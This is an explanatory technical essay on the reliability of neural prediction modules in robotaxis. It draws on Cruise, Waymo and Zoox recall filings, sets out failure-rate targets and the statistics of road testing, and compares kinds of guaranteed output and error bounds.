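# Output bounds and reliability requirements for black-box prediction modules in self-driving cars

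## What does a prediction module do, and how has it failed on the road?

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car, with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Zoox, owned by Amazon, run such cars as robotaxis in American cities. The software must locate other road users and estimate where they will be a few seconds from now, because a gap in traffic may close before the car reaches it. The prediction module produces this estimate. It is usually a neural network, a model whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers (its weights) that a training procedure has fitted to recorded traffic. Engineers cannot tell from the weights what the network will forecast in a new scene.

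That is a problem for a component on which braking depends. One response is to ask for a guarantee from outside the module. An output bound guarantees that the module's output stays within a stated range, while an error bound guarantees that the true outcome lies within a stated distance or region around the output. What the guarantee must achieve depends on what the module does and how it fails. Two American recalls, both over collisions in 2023, show unusually clearly how such modules can fail.

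### From sensor data to the brakes

Suppose a city bus at a stop starts to pull out in front of a robotaxi. The robotaxi's software stack, a chain of programs, turns sensor data into a braking command. First, perception uses camera images and laser and radar measurements to produce a list of objects, including the bus with its length, position, heading and speed. The prediction module uses this list to forecast where the bus will go. The planner then uses the forecast to choose the car's own path, here slowing down to let the bus in, and control converts that path into steering and brake pressure. Zoox engineers describe perception, prediction and planning in this order in Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*.

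The module usually works from the output of the perception system rather than raw sensor data. Zoox draws the scene as a top-down picture with about 60 layers and feeds that to the network. One layer might mark pedestrians who are holding a phone, since they tend to behave differently. Motional, another robotaxi developer, uses a lane map, the crosswalks, the state of the traffic lights, and the recent motion of the car and everyone around it, according to its *Improving Multi-Task Agent Behavior Prediction*. In both designs, if perception gets the bus's speed wrong, the prediction module starts from the wrong speed.

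What comes out is several possible paths for each road user, each with a probability. For the bus, to invent some numbers, the module might give 0.7 to "pulls out and keeps going", 0.2 to "pulls out and stops" and 0.1 to "stays at the kerb". In Motional's *Predicting the Future*, the company describes its version as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which for M candidate paths is

p(y) = π₁ N(y; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_M N(y; μ_M, Σ_M).

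Here y is the road user's future position, μ_m is the position on candidate path m, Σ_m is the spread around it, and the weights π_m are the probabilities of the paths and sum to 1. A Gaussian is never exactly zero, so a forecast of this form gives every position some probability density. It fails when it gives almost none to the position the road user then takes.

Zoox's and Motional's prediction modules both forecast about eight seconds ahead and update ten times a second. A car at 40 mph covers roughly 140 metres in eight seconds, and in an hour of driving the module produces 36,000 rounds of forecasts. Frequent updates provide protection because, if the bus brakes unexpectedly, the module can account for it in the next forecast, a tenth of a second later. This only helps if the new information actually changes the forecast.

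The network learns its probabilities from the recordings. Kai Wang of Zoox explains to Amazon Science that nobody has to label the training data by hand, because the recordings already show where everything moved next. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to those movements. A manoeuvre that hardly occurs in the recordings can therefore end up with hardly any probability, and training does not guarantee that paths given a probability of 0.9 are taken nine times in ten on streets the fleet has not driven.

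Newer designs separate prediction from planning less clearly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single learned decoder that forecasts other road users and generates the car's own candidate paths.

### Why reading the module does not help

People mean either of two things when they call such a module a black box. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) defines a black box as a model whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but impossible for humans to understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) draws nearly the same distinction, between a function that is proprietary and one that is too complicated to comprehend, and puts deep learning models in the second group.

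A carmaker that buys a prediction module from a supplier may have no access to the network's weights, though a contract could in principle provide it. A carmaker that trained the network itself has all the weights but may not understand the network much better. It can still use some methods of proving properties of the network that require access to the weights, because a computer can do the calculations even if no human understands what the weights mean.

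Reviewers usually check safety software by reading it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a table of software verification methods, reproduced in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), that includes walk-through, inspection, control flow and data flow analysis, and static code analysis. Among other things, reviewers have to show that the source code complies with its design specification. This makes sense for a hand-written rule. If the specification requires braking whenever the gap ahead is shorter than the stopping distance, a reviewer can find the line that compares the two and check that the inequality is the right way round.

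A neural network has source code too, but the code is mostly a short routine of multiplications and additions. A reviewer could quickly confirm that the routine is correct and still know nothing about how the network handles buses, because that depends on the weights. There is also no specification to check the weights against. Nobody has written down the correct forecast for every traffic scene, and networks are trained because nobody can.

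Code coverage is also a poor measure of testing for neural networks. It is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have executed, and in ordinary software an unexecuted branch indicates a situation that nobody has tried. In a typical network, every input passes through the same operations, so one test scene can bring coverage close to 100 percent. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning in cars, lists inspection and structural coverage among the practices that need special treatment for neural networks, and concludes that some of the standard's process requirements cannot apply to learned software. Both papers on the standard are from 2018, but the difficulty remains because it comes from how networks compute.

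That leaves testing the outputs. The common yardstick is average displacement error, the mean distance between forecast positions ŷ_t and actual positions y_t over the T time steps of a forecast:

ADE = (1/T) (‖ŷ₁ − y₁‖ + … + ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖),

which developers then average over all test cases. An average of this kind is nearly blind to rare failures. If a model is off by 20 metres in one case out of 100,000, that case adds a fifth of a millimetre to the score. Kapania (2025), in *Why is Behavior Prediction Important for Autonomous Driving?*, reports from Motional that better aggregate scores do not always bring better behaviour on the road. His company now assembles special test and training sets around critical situations, one of which is large buses and trucks cutting into the lane. He also warns that larger models can produce unrealistic forecasts, such as a car about to parallel park when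 it is merely slowing for a stop sign.

### The bus that hid its own front

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. A robotaxi "recall" is normally a software update that the company has already released, and the paperwork remains as a record of the defect.

On March 23, 2023, in San Francisco, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, came up behind an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. The bus was pulling out of a stop, and at first the car's sensors had both sections in view. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section blocked the view of the front one, and then the bus slowed down. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software determined that the hidden front section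 was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. It hit the bus at about 10 mph, causing minor damage to the car's front fender and no injuries, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*.

The car responded to its forecast for a part of the bus it could not see and gave too little weight to the rear section, even though that section was slowing directly ahead in plain view. Cruise installed a fix on all its cars within two days, and the recall covers 300 units.

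Cruise reported in the filing that a software release on January 12, ten weeks before the collision, introduced the flaw. It stresses that the collision was rare because its cars met buses like this one every day, had driven over a million miles without a driver, and had no other collision from the same problem. This record is less reassuring than it sounds because the cars drove only part of those miles with the flawed software, and Cruise does not state how much.

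### The pickup that two cars hit

On December 11, 2023, in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove straight along the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane struck the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Both contacts were at low relative speed and hurt nobody, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 units.

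Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup, which led the car to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo has not published the forecast itself, but a plausible explanation is that vehicles nearly always travel roughly the way they point, and the pickup did not. Waymo began releasing the new software on December 20 and reached the last car on January 12, 2024, so parts of the fleet drove for a month with a flaw that had already caused two collisions. Waymo judged the chance of meeting another such combination to be exceptionally low.

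### What the filings leave open

In both filings, the field for the cause of the defect on NHTSA's form reads "NR", for "not reported". Elsewhere on the form, both companies attribute the collision to an inaccurate prediction, but neither identifies the component that produced it or mentions a learned model. Cruise left the component's name blank, and Waymo named its entire driving system.

The 2023 collisions show that the car acted on a wrong forecast of another vehicle's motion, but they don't prove that a neural network failed. Cruise's account would fit a hand-written rule about how jointed vehicles move just as well. It would also fit an error in tracking, which is part of perception, if the tracker assumed that the hidden section of the bus kept moving at its last known speed. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), on needless hard braking with another vehicle or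 a cyclist close behind, is more precise. It separates inaccurate prediction from reduced sensor precision and from mistaken reactions to a risk ahead.

The forecast also appears to have been confident, since a planner that received a substantial probability of the bus stopping should have braked earlier. This is an inference from behaviour, because neither company released probabilities. In a later case, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) explicitly gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction". At speeds above 40 mph, when another car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could predict that it would continue into the lane, and plan accordingly until it was too late to avoid a collision.

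The cars in San Francisco and Phoenix updated their forecasts ten times a second, but they still crashed because the conditions that misled the software persisted from one update to the next. The front of the bus stayed hidden, and the pickup stayed at its odd angle. A random error lasting a tenth of a second would probably have done no harm.

Prediction errors can recur from car to car because the cars run the same software. Both Waymo cars had the same software flaw and made the same mistake when they met the same pickup. Two human drivers might also have misjudged it, but they would not have been running the same program. In December 2023, 444 vehicles had the flaw. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a 2026 recall covered thousands of vehicles after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones.

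### Nothing was broken

Neither filing indicates that a part had stopped working. If a camera cable had come loose or a memory chip had corrupted a number, a mechanic could have restored the car to its design by replacing the part. Here the software apparently ran as its developers had built it but could not handle the scene. Replacing the computer with an identical one would not have helped, and the second Waymo car came close to testing this.

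Safety engineers treat these as separate problems, with separate standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, including those from sensors or learned models that don't perform well enough. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) compares which weaknesses of neural networks each standard covers. According to the paper, ISO 21448 covers failures to generalize to cases unlike the training data, but ISO 26262 does not.

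It is harder to judge that prediction software is insufficient than that it is broken, though. Cruise wrote that its software's performance in the bus collision was "not good enough", and few would disagree, since the company also called the bus's behaviour reasonable and predictable. An earlier recall is harder to judge. In June 2022 a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when another car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard in the intersection. The other car went straight on and hit it. Most human drivers would probably have expected the right turn too, and the police put most of the fault on the other driver. Cruise changed the software anyway. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) lists one such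 incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind, but doesn't give an acceptable number.

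## How rarely may the module fail, and can road testing show it?

Cruise's one collision in more than 123,560 left turns is hard to judge without a limit to compare it with. Engineers usually take such limits from the crash record of human drivers or from the failure rates that safety standards allow for equipment. Both kinds of limit are so low that a company would have to drive hundreds of millions or billions of miles to confirm that its cars meet them.

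### Limits taken from human drivers

*Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Neish and Manning, 2022) puts the American road death rate in 2019 at 1.11 per 100 million vehicle miles, which corresponds to 1.02 fatal crashes over the same distance. At an average of 25 mph, a plausible speed for city driving, that is one fatal crash in about four million hours of driving.

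"As safe as a human driver" is an imprecise standard because crash rates depend heavily on where people drive. Waymo's Safety Impact hub, which compares the company's cars with human drivers in the same areas, gives the human rate of injury crashes as 2.03 per million miles in Phoenix and 7.25 in San Francisco. A robotaxi with four injury crashes per million miles would be safer than human drivers in San Francisco but about twice as dangerous as those in Phoenix. These averages also include drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. In an earlier study of collision avoidance, Waymo used a higher standard, comparing its software with a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road.

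Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, review several rules that other industries use to choose a limit. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. A British principle requires operators to keep reducing a risk until going further would take unreasonable cost or effort. Studies of self-driving cars have used limits ranging from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer. Reid and colleagues want road vehicles to eventually match the safety of airliners, which by their estimate is around one death in ten billion miles. No measurement can settle which limit is right, but one that is a hundred times stricter takes about a hundred times as much driving to confirm.

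### The figure of 10⁻⁸ per hour

The other common limit is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours of driving. It applies to the top grade in ISO 26262, which ranks hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Engineers rate each hazard on how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in situations where it could occur, and how easily a driver could still control the car. A hazard gets a D only if it has the worst rating on all three, as with an airbag that goes off for no reason (Lohn, 2020, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*). A driverless car has nobody to take control, so a badly wrong forecast in fast traffic would probably get a D as well.

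ISO 26262 applies the 10⁻⁸ rate only to random hardware faults, such as a worn-out chip or a memory cell flipped by radiation. Manufacturers can estimate how often these faults occur because they have sold millions of identical parts that fail more or less independently. The standard sets no such rate for software. Developers of a D-rated program must instead follow stricter procedures for specifying, reviewing and testing it. Lohn quotes the reason from the aviation software standard DO-178C: the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures".

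Authors who write about learned software use the number anyway. Lohn knows that it is restricted to hardware and uses it as a rough guide. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) gives it as the limit for road vehicles in general and does not mention the restriction.

There is a decent argument for holding learned components to the numerical limits already set for safety sensors. A learned component is wrong some fraction of the time even when its developers have followed every procedure, so procedures alone cannot limit the harm. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) compares such a component to a distance sensor, whose readings also vary with the surroundings. It proposes using the limits in IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for safety sensors on machinery, on how often a reading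 may be dangerously wrong.

The argument against is that the two kinds of failure behave differently. A worn chip fails at some unpredictable hour. A prediction network repeats its error whenever it meets the same input, so its failure rate depends on how often the streets produce such inputs. Dong and colleagues make this dependence explicit for image classifiers by defining the failure probability as

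λ = ∫ F(x) Op(x) dx,

where F(x) is 1 if the component fails on input x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x), the operational profile, is the probability density of x being the next input. If the company moves the car from Phoenix to San Francisco, Op changes and so does λ, although nobody has touched the software. A chip's failure rate would hardly notice the move.

The number still seems reasonable as a limit on how often a car's software may cause serious harm, as long as anyone who uses it also states which roads and conditions it applies to. Meeting this limit is not enough for a module to comply with ISO 26262.

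### Dividing a target among components

Both kinds of limit apply to the car or to one of its functions, and the prediction module can only have a share. Reid and colleagues work through one way of dividing up the total. They start from the deaths per mile they are willing to accept and write

accepted deaths per mile = P(fatal | accident) × (P_vehicle + P_driver),

where P_vehicle is the rate of dangerous failures in the mechanical parts and P_driver the rate for the driving system. They assume that one accident in 100 is fatal and set both rates at 10⁻⁸ per mile, which comes to one death in five billion miles. Localization, the software that works out where the car is on its map, then gets a tenth of the driving system's share, or 10⁻⁹ failures per mile. They keep it that small because an error in the car's position spreads to everything downstream. All three authors work for Xona Space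 Systems, a satellite navigation company, so they have a commercial interest in strict requirements for positioning, though the method doesn't depend on it.

If prediction also got a tenth, its limit would be 10⁻⁹ per mile, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 25 mph. This limit is close to the number from ISO 26262, even though the limit comes from airline safety. The agreement is partly luck, because a different guess at the share of fatal accidents would change the limit.

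Dong and colleagues describe a more systematic method. It begins with a hazard and operability study, a technique from the chemical industry. A group of experts goes through every flow of data in the system with a list of guide words, such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value", and asks what would follow from each. Their example is an underwater inspection robot. In the flow of data from object detection to path planning, "wrong value" could mean a misclassified object, which could cause erratic navigation and a collision with the equipment the robot is inspecting. For the robotaxi behind the bus, "too late" would cover a forecast that the bus will stop a second later than it really does.

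The analysts then write each hazard as a chain of events from cause to accident and join the chains into a fault tree, with the accident at the top, component failures at the bottom, and logic gates connecting them. If any one of several failures can cause the accident, an OR gate adds their rates, which is accurate as long as the rates are small. Suppose the accident is hitting a vehicle that has stopped ahead, the limit is 10⁻⁸ per hour, and an error in perception, prediction, planning or control can cause it. An equal split gives each component 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If prediction is the hardest of the four to improve, the analysts might give it 7 × 10⁻⁹ and the others 10⁻⁹ each, for the same total. Dong and colleagues expect several rounds of these calculations, with retraining in between. If an accident requires two failures at once, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. A monitor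 that catches bad forecasts can therefore raise the module's allowed failure rate, provided that it does not fail on the same scenes.

The tree contains only hazards that somebody thought of. A team in early 2023 might well have listed "vehicle under tow" and still missed a pickup towed backwards at an angle.

### The allowance for a single forecast

To see what such a limit demands, suppose that the prediction module gets the whole 10⁻⁸ per hour and that nothing downstream catches its errors. Morikawa and Matsubara give a formula for converting an hourly limit into a requirement on each output:

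P > 1 − L/D.

L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, D is the number of times per hour the system calls the component, and P is the probability that an output is acceptable. The module produces ten rounds of forecasts a second, so D is 36,000 and L/D is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³. This allows at most one unacceptable round in about 3.6 trillion.

This is far too strict, because it treats every error as harmful. Most wrong forecasts concern road users who are nowhere near the car's path, and the next round often corrects the rest before the car has reacted. The errors also aren't independent. If the module is wrong about the bus for three seconds, it produces 30 bad rounds, but together they can cause at most one collision with the bus.

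A better count is the number of situations in which a wrong forecast could cause a crash. Assuming ten such situations an hour, D is 10 and the module may fail in one situation in a billion. With 100 an hour, the allowed failure rate would be 10⁻¹⁰ per situation, and with one it would be 10⁻⁸. The two ways of counting differ by a factor of 3,600 for the same module and hourly limit, so a required accuracy means little unless its author explains what counts as one use of the module.

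Lohn does a similar calculation for image recognition. A classifier processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to stay below one failure in 1,000 hours. That failure rate is still 100,000 times the limit for ASIL D. When he wrote, the best classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were wrong more than one time in 100, even with five guesses per picture.

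### What benchmark misses measure

In public forecasting benchmarks, the closest thing to a failure is a miss. In Argoverse 2, a set of recorded traffic scenes from the former developer Argo AI, a model proposes six paths for a road user over the next six seconds. The case is a miss if none of the paths ends within two metres of the road user's true position. Leading entries in 2023 and 2024 missed in roughly 13 to 16 percent of cases, which is over 100 million times the allowance of one in a billion. A newer model that missed a tenth as often would still exceed the allowance by a factor of more than 10 million.

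A miss is much less serious than a crash, though. A robotaxi gets a new forecast every tenth of a second, so it doesn't commit to one for six seconds. If a car ahead pulls away faster than forecast and ends up three metres further on, the forecast counts as a miss but nobody is in danger. Argoverse 2 also consists of scenes chosen for interesting behaviour, so it is harder than an ordinary hour of driving. Waymo's public benchmark allows more error for faster road users and longer forecasts, and more along the direction of travel than across it. This is closer to what matters for safety, but it still ignores whether the error was in the robotaxi's path.

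The miss rate also overlooks some dangerous forecasts, because it scores only the best of the six paths and ignores the probability the model gave that path. If a model gives a probability of 0.001 to the path in which the bus stops, and the bus stops, the forecast counts as a hit, although a planner that received it might well keep going. This is a serious weakness for judging the failures in the recall filings, where the cars seem to have been too sure of the wrong outcome.

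Goldman and Tsotsos raise a more basic objection, which applies to any score on a held-out test set. A statistician can infer a real-world error rate from a sample only if the sample was drawn at random. People who build image collections instead choose categories and fill them with whatever pictures they can find. The collection may therefore differ from the world in ways nobody controlled for, and enlarging it doesn't help. As evidence, they cite classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had assembled these by the same procedure as the originals.

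They allow an exception when the process that generates the data also selects the sample. A hospital that tests a model on every X-ray it took in a year has something like a random sample of its own X-rays, as long as the next year is similar. Similarly, a robotaxi company that evaluates its prediction module on everything its fleet recorded has a fair sample of that fleet's driving, but not of driving in the next city it expands to.

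### How much driving a test would take

Road testing avoids the problem of the artificial test set, but it runs into the rarity of the failures. Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). If a fleet drives T hours without a failure, the tester can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate for which such a clean record would have had a probability below 0.05. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

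λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

To show a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the fleet must therefore drive 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, which is 7.5 billion miles at 25 mph. If the fleet has one failure, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and with two it rises to 6.3, so the fleet would have to drive further.

The same formula gives the failure-free distance for milder limits. The first two rows use the human rates for all of Waymo's areas together.

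| Limit to demonstrate | Rate | Miles without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human rate of injury crashes | 3.91 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Human rate of crashes with serious injury or death | 0.23 per million miles | 13 million |
| US rate of fatal crashes, 2019 | 1.02 per 100 million miles | 294 million |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour at 25 mph | 4 per 10 billion miles | 7.5 billion |

The argument comes from aviation and computing. Butler and Finelli (1993) made it about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They added that running several separately written versions of a program does not solve the problem, because the calculation then assumes the versions fail independently, and testing cannot establish that to the required precision either. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini used probability theory to address the same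 problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, they should put the probability that it runs another s hours without failing at about t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of another 1,000 is only about 50%.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

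### What Waymo's mileage can settle

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, 275 million driverless miles was hypothetical. In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June. It counted 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death, than for human drivers over the same distance.

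Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to establish a reliable injury-crash rate. The hub's figures through March 2026 show 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars, based on more than 150 crashes over 220.6 million miles, against 3.91 for human drivers. The human figure includes an upward correction because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's rate is still about 73 percent lower.

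The count is much smaller for crashes with serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about three by March, while the human benchmark predicts about 50 over the same distance. With three events, the 95 percent upper bound is about 7.8, or 0.035 per million miles. This is less than a sixth of the human rate, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference here either.

Even if a fleet drove 270 million miles without a fatal crash, that would not show, by the usual 95 percent standard, that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three fatal crashes in that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have none about once in 16 tries. Federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death involving a Waymo car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A motorcyclist ran into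 the back of the car, fell, and was hit by another car that fled. Nothing in that account puts the blame on Waymo's software, but the comparison with human drivers counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low.

Waymo's 270 million miles are too few to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. At 25 mph, they amount to about 11 million hours, and even with no failures, that would only bring the upper bound down to 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly 30 times too high. Showing 10⁻⁸ would take about 7.5 billion miles without a failure. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 7.5 billion in about 36 years.

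Outside researchers have partly confirmed the comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, studied 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, from the French technology site Clubic, adds that injury crashes were 81 percent rarer, but that in Austin Waymo's cars crashed 4 percent more often than human drivers. The hub reports 79 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin by March 2026. The two Austin figures cover different years and kinds of crash, so both may be right.

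According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), critics object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old ones, and so mostly measures the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, answers this fairly well. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models, close to the 92 percent reduction against all cars. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University makes a criticism that is harder to answer, also reported by Infobae, that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. The bus and the pickup were unusual cases with slight damage, so they would barely affect an injury rate.

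These numbers also don't give a failure rate for the prediction module alone. They include crashes in which someone else drove into a Waymo car that had forecast everything correctly, and they leave out every bad forecast that caused no crash because the planner had kept a safety margin. They cover only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles to compare. They are good evidence that the whole car injures fewer people than human drivers do in those cities.

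### Can other evidence replace the miles?

Companies can supplement road testing with billions of miles in simulation. Waymo engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in the place of the people involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other party. This is useful evidence about the mistakes that humans make, but by design it includes no crashes that only a robotaxi would have, such as one caused by trusting a wrong forecast about the hidden half of a bus.

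Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it seems. A plain simulation needs about a billion runs to estimate the probability of an event that happens once in a billion runs. Dong and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks the rare event into a sequence of less rare ones. The simulator finds the worst tenth of its runs, generates new runs that are at least as bad, and repeats. Nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a billion, so with 1,000 runs per step the estimate takes around 9,000 runs.

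The result is only correct if the simulated world produces dangerous situations as often as the real one does. This is especially hard to ensure when testing a prediction module, because the simulator needs a model of how people drive, which is also what the module is supposed to predict. If both are built from the same recordings, a simulated bus will tend to do what the module predicts. Dong and colleagues accept simulation as evidence if its developers can justify its realism, cover enough scenarios and check it against some real testing. Developers can use road data to check how often simulated drivers brake hard, but the data contains too few one-in-a-billion situations to check whether the simulator produces them at the right rate.

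Another reply is that companies already have evidence from design reviews, test tracks and earlier versions of the software. A Bayesian calculation can combine this prior evidence with the miles driven, but the result depends on prior probabilities, and people rarely have precise ones. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few of these probabilities and assumes the worst about the rest.

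Suppose that engineers are willing to say only that, with probability θ, the failure rate is at or below some very good value ε, and that the limit they have to meet is p. The least favourable prior that fits this puts θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because those are the unacceptable rates that a clean record has most trouble ruling out. After T hours without a failure, their confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

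θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)).

If p = 10⁻⁸ and ε = 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers who begin 90 percent sure reach 95 percent after about 83 million hours, or 2.1 billion miles. That is almost three quarters less than the 7.5 billion. If they begin 50 percent sure, they need 8.2 billion miles, which is more than the 7.5 billion. The method therefore helps only those who are already nearly convinced.

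Some of Dong's co-authors had earlier proposed a Bayesian treatment of road testing, but the later paper concedes that they did not discuss where the prior knowledge would come from. It proposes estimating failure probabilities from the operational profile and from tests of how the classifier behaves on small variations of known inputs. On a toy problem, sorting points in a square into two classes, this gave an upper bound of about 0.005 on the probability of a wrong answer. That bound is far above one in a billion, though the example was meant only to illustrate the method.

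Near-misses, such as hard braking and narrow gaps, are a third source of evidence. They are far more common than crashes, so a fleet can measure their rate in weeks. To estimate a crash rate from them, the company has to know how many near-misses occur per crash, and this ratio may differ between human drivers and software. A cautious robotaxi might brake hard several times a day and never hit anything, while one that makes confident but wrong predictions might hit the back of a bus with no near-miss beforehand.

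Road testing can measure a prediction module's errors more easily than those of most other components, because every forecast can be compared with what the road user does seconds later. Engineers can count the times a vehicle went somewhere the module had nearly ruled out, even when no collision followed. Every hour of recordings adds to that count, so they can estimate an error rate of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 quite well. To turn that into a rate of harm, they still need to know how often an error of that size would lead to a crash.

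### Updates and the value of old miles

All of these calculations assume that the software stays the same, but robotaxi companies change theirs often. Safety standards let a component qualify as "proven in use" based on its record. Morikawa and Matsubara explain that the program must be identical down to the last bit, the processor must be the same, and the record must be long, for example a year or more under the general standard IEC 61508. They rate this as one of the cheapest ways to qualify a learned component, but note that the developers may not retrain it.

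The strictness makes sense for neural networks because retraining can change every weight at once. An engineer who changes the rule for buses in a hand-written program can often show that the rule for cyclists is untouched, but no one can identify the part of a network that handles cyclists. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers must validate the whole system again after any retraining. An update introduced the flaw behind Cruise's bus collision, which illustrates the danger even if no network was at fault.

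Waymo's published rates pool all versions of its software. The company reasonably explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a statistical comparison. It adds that studies of automatic emergency braking have long pooled different versions and even different manufacturers. Pooling is fine for measuring whether the fleet has reduced injuries so far. For a newly released version, the old miles are evidence of its safety only to the extent that the new software is no worse than the old, and the crash record cannot show that. Waymo relies on a separate safety review before each release.

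Suppose one version ran unchanged on the whole fleet for three months, covering 50 million miles. If it had no crashes with a serious injury, the upper bound on its rate of such crashes would be 0.06 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.23. The same record would provide almost no evidence about its rate of fatal crashes, because human drivers would average only about half a fatal crash over that distance.

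Recordings remain more useful than test miles after a software change. Engineers can run a new prediction module on old sensor data and compare its forecasts with what happened next, so they can test every release on the bus, the pickup and millions of ordinary scenes before it reaches a car. The comparison is unreliable where other people were reacting to the robotaxi. If the new software would have braked earlier, the cyclist behind it would have reacted differently, and the recording doesn't show how.

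## What does a guaranteed bound promise, and why does safety depend on it?

A guaranteed bound limits how far wrong a prediction module can be, so the planner can leave enough room, whereas road testing measures how often the module goes wrong. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 mph. The driver can avoid speeding by staying 5 mph below the limit, without knowing how the speedometer works. This works only if the guarantee limits the gap between the reading and the true speed, and some guarantees for prediction modules don't limit the equivalent gap between the prediction and what actually happens.

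### Three guarantees that sound alike

The simplest guarantee limits the range of the output. A programmer can ensure that no predicted speed exceeds 70 m/s with a line of code that replaces any higher value with 70. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar limit to pedestrian forecasts, forcing each predicted coordinate to stay between its lowest and highest values on the training data. Such a limit holds for every possible input and catches absurd outputs, but almost any mistake a real module makes would fall within it.

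A stability guarantee limits how much the forecast changes when the input changes slightly. This matters because perception never measures positions exactly, and because an attacker might try to exploit a sensitive module. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TrajPAC*, call this property pure robustness. For a module f that makes a single forecast, it means that for every input x′ within a distance r of x,

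D(f(x′), f(x)) ≤ s,

where D is the average distance between two paths and s is the largest change allowed. The path that the road user really takes doesn't appear in the formula. It does appear in an error bound, D(f(x), y) ≤ s, where y is the true path. Only the error bound is like the guarantee on the speedometer.

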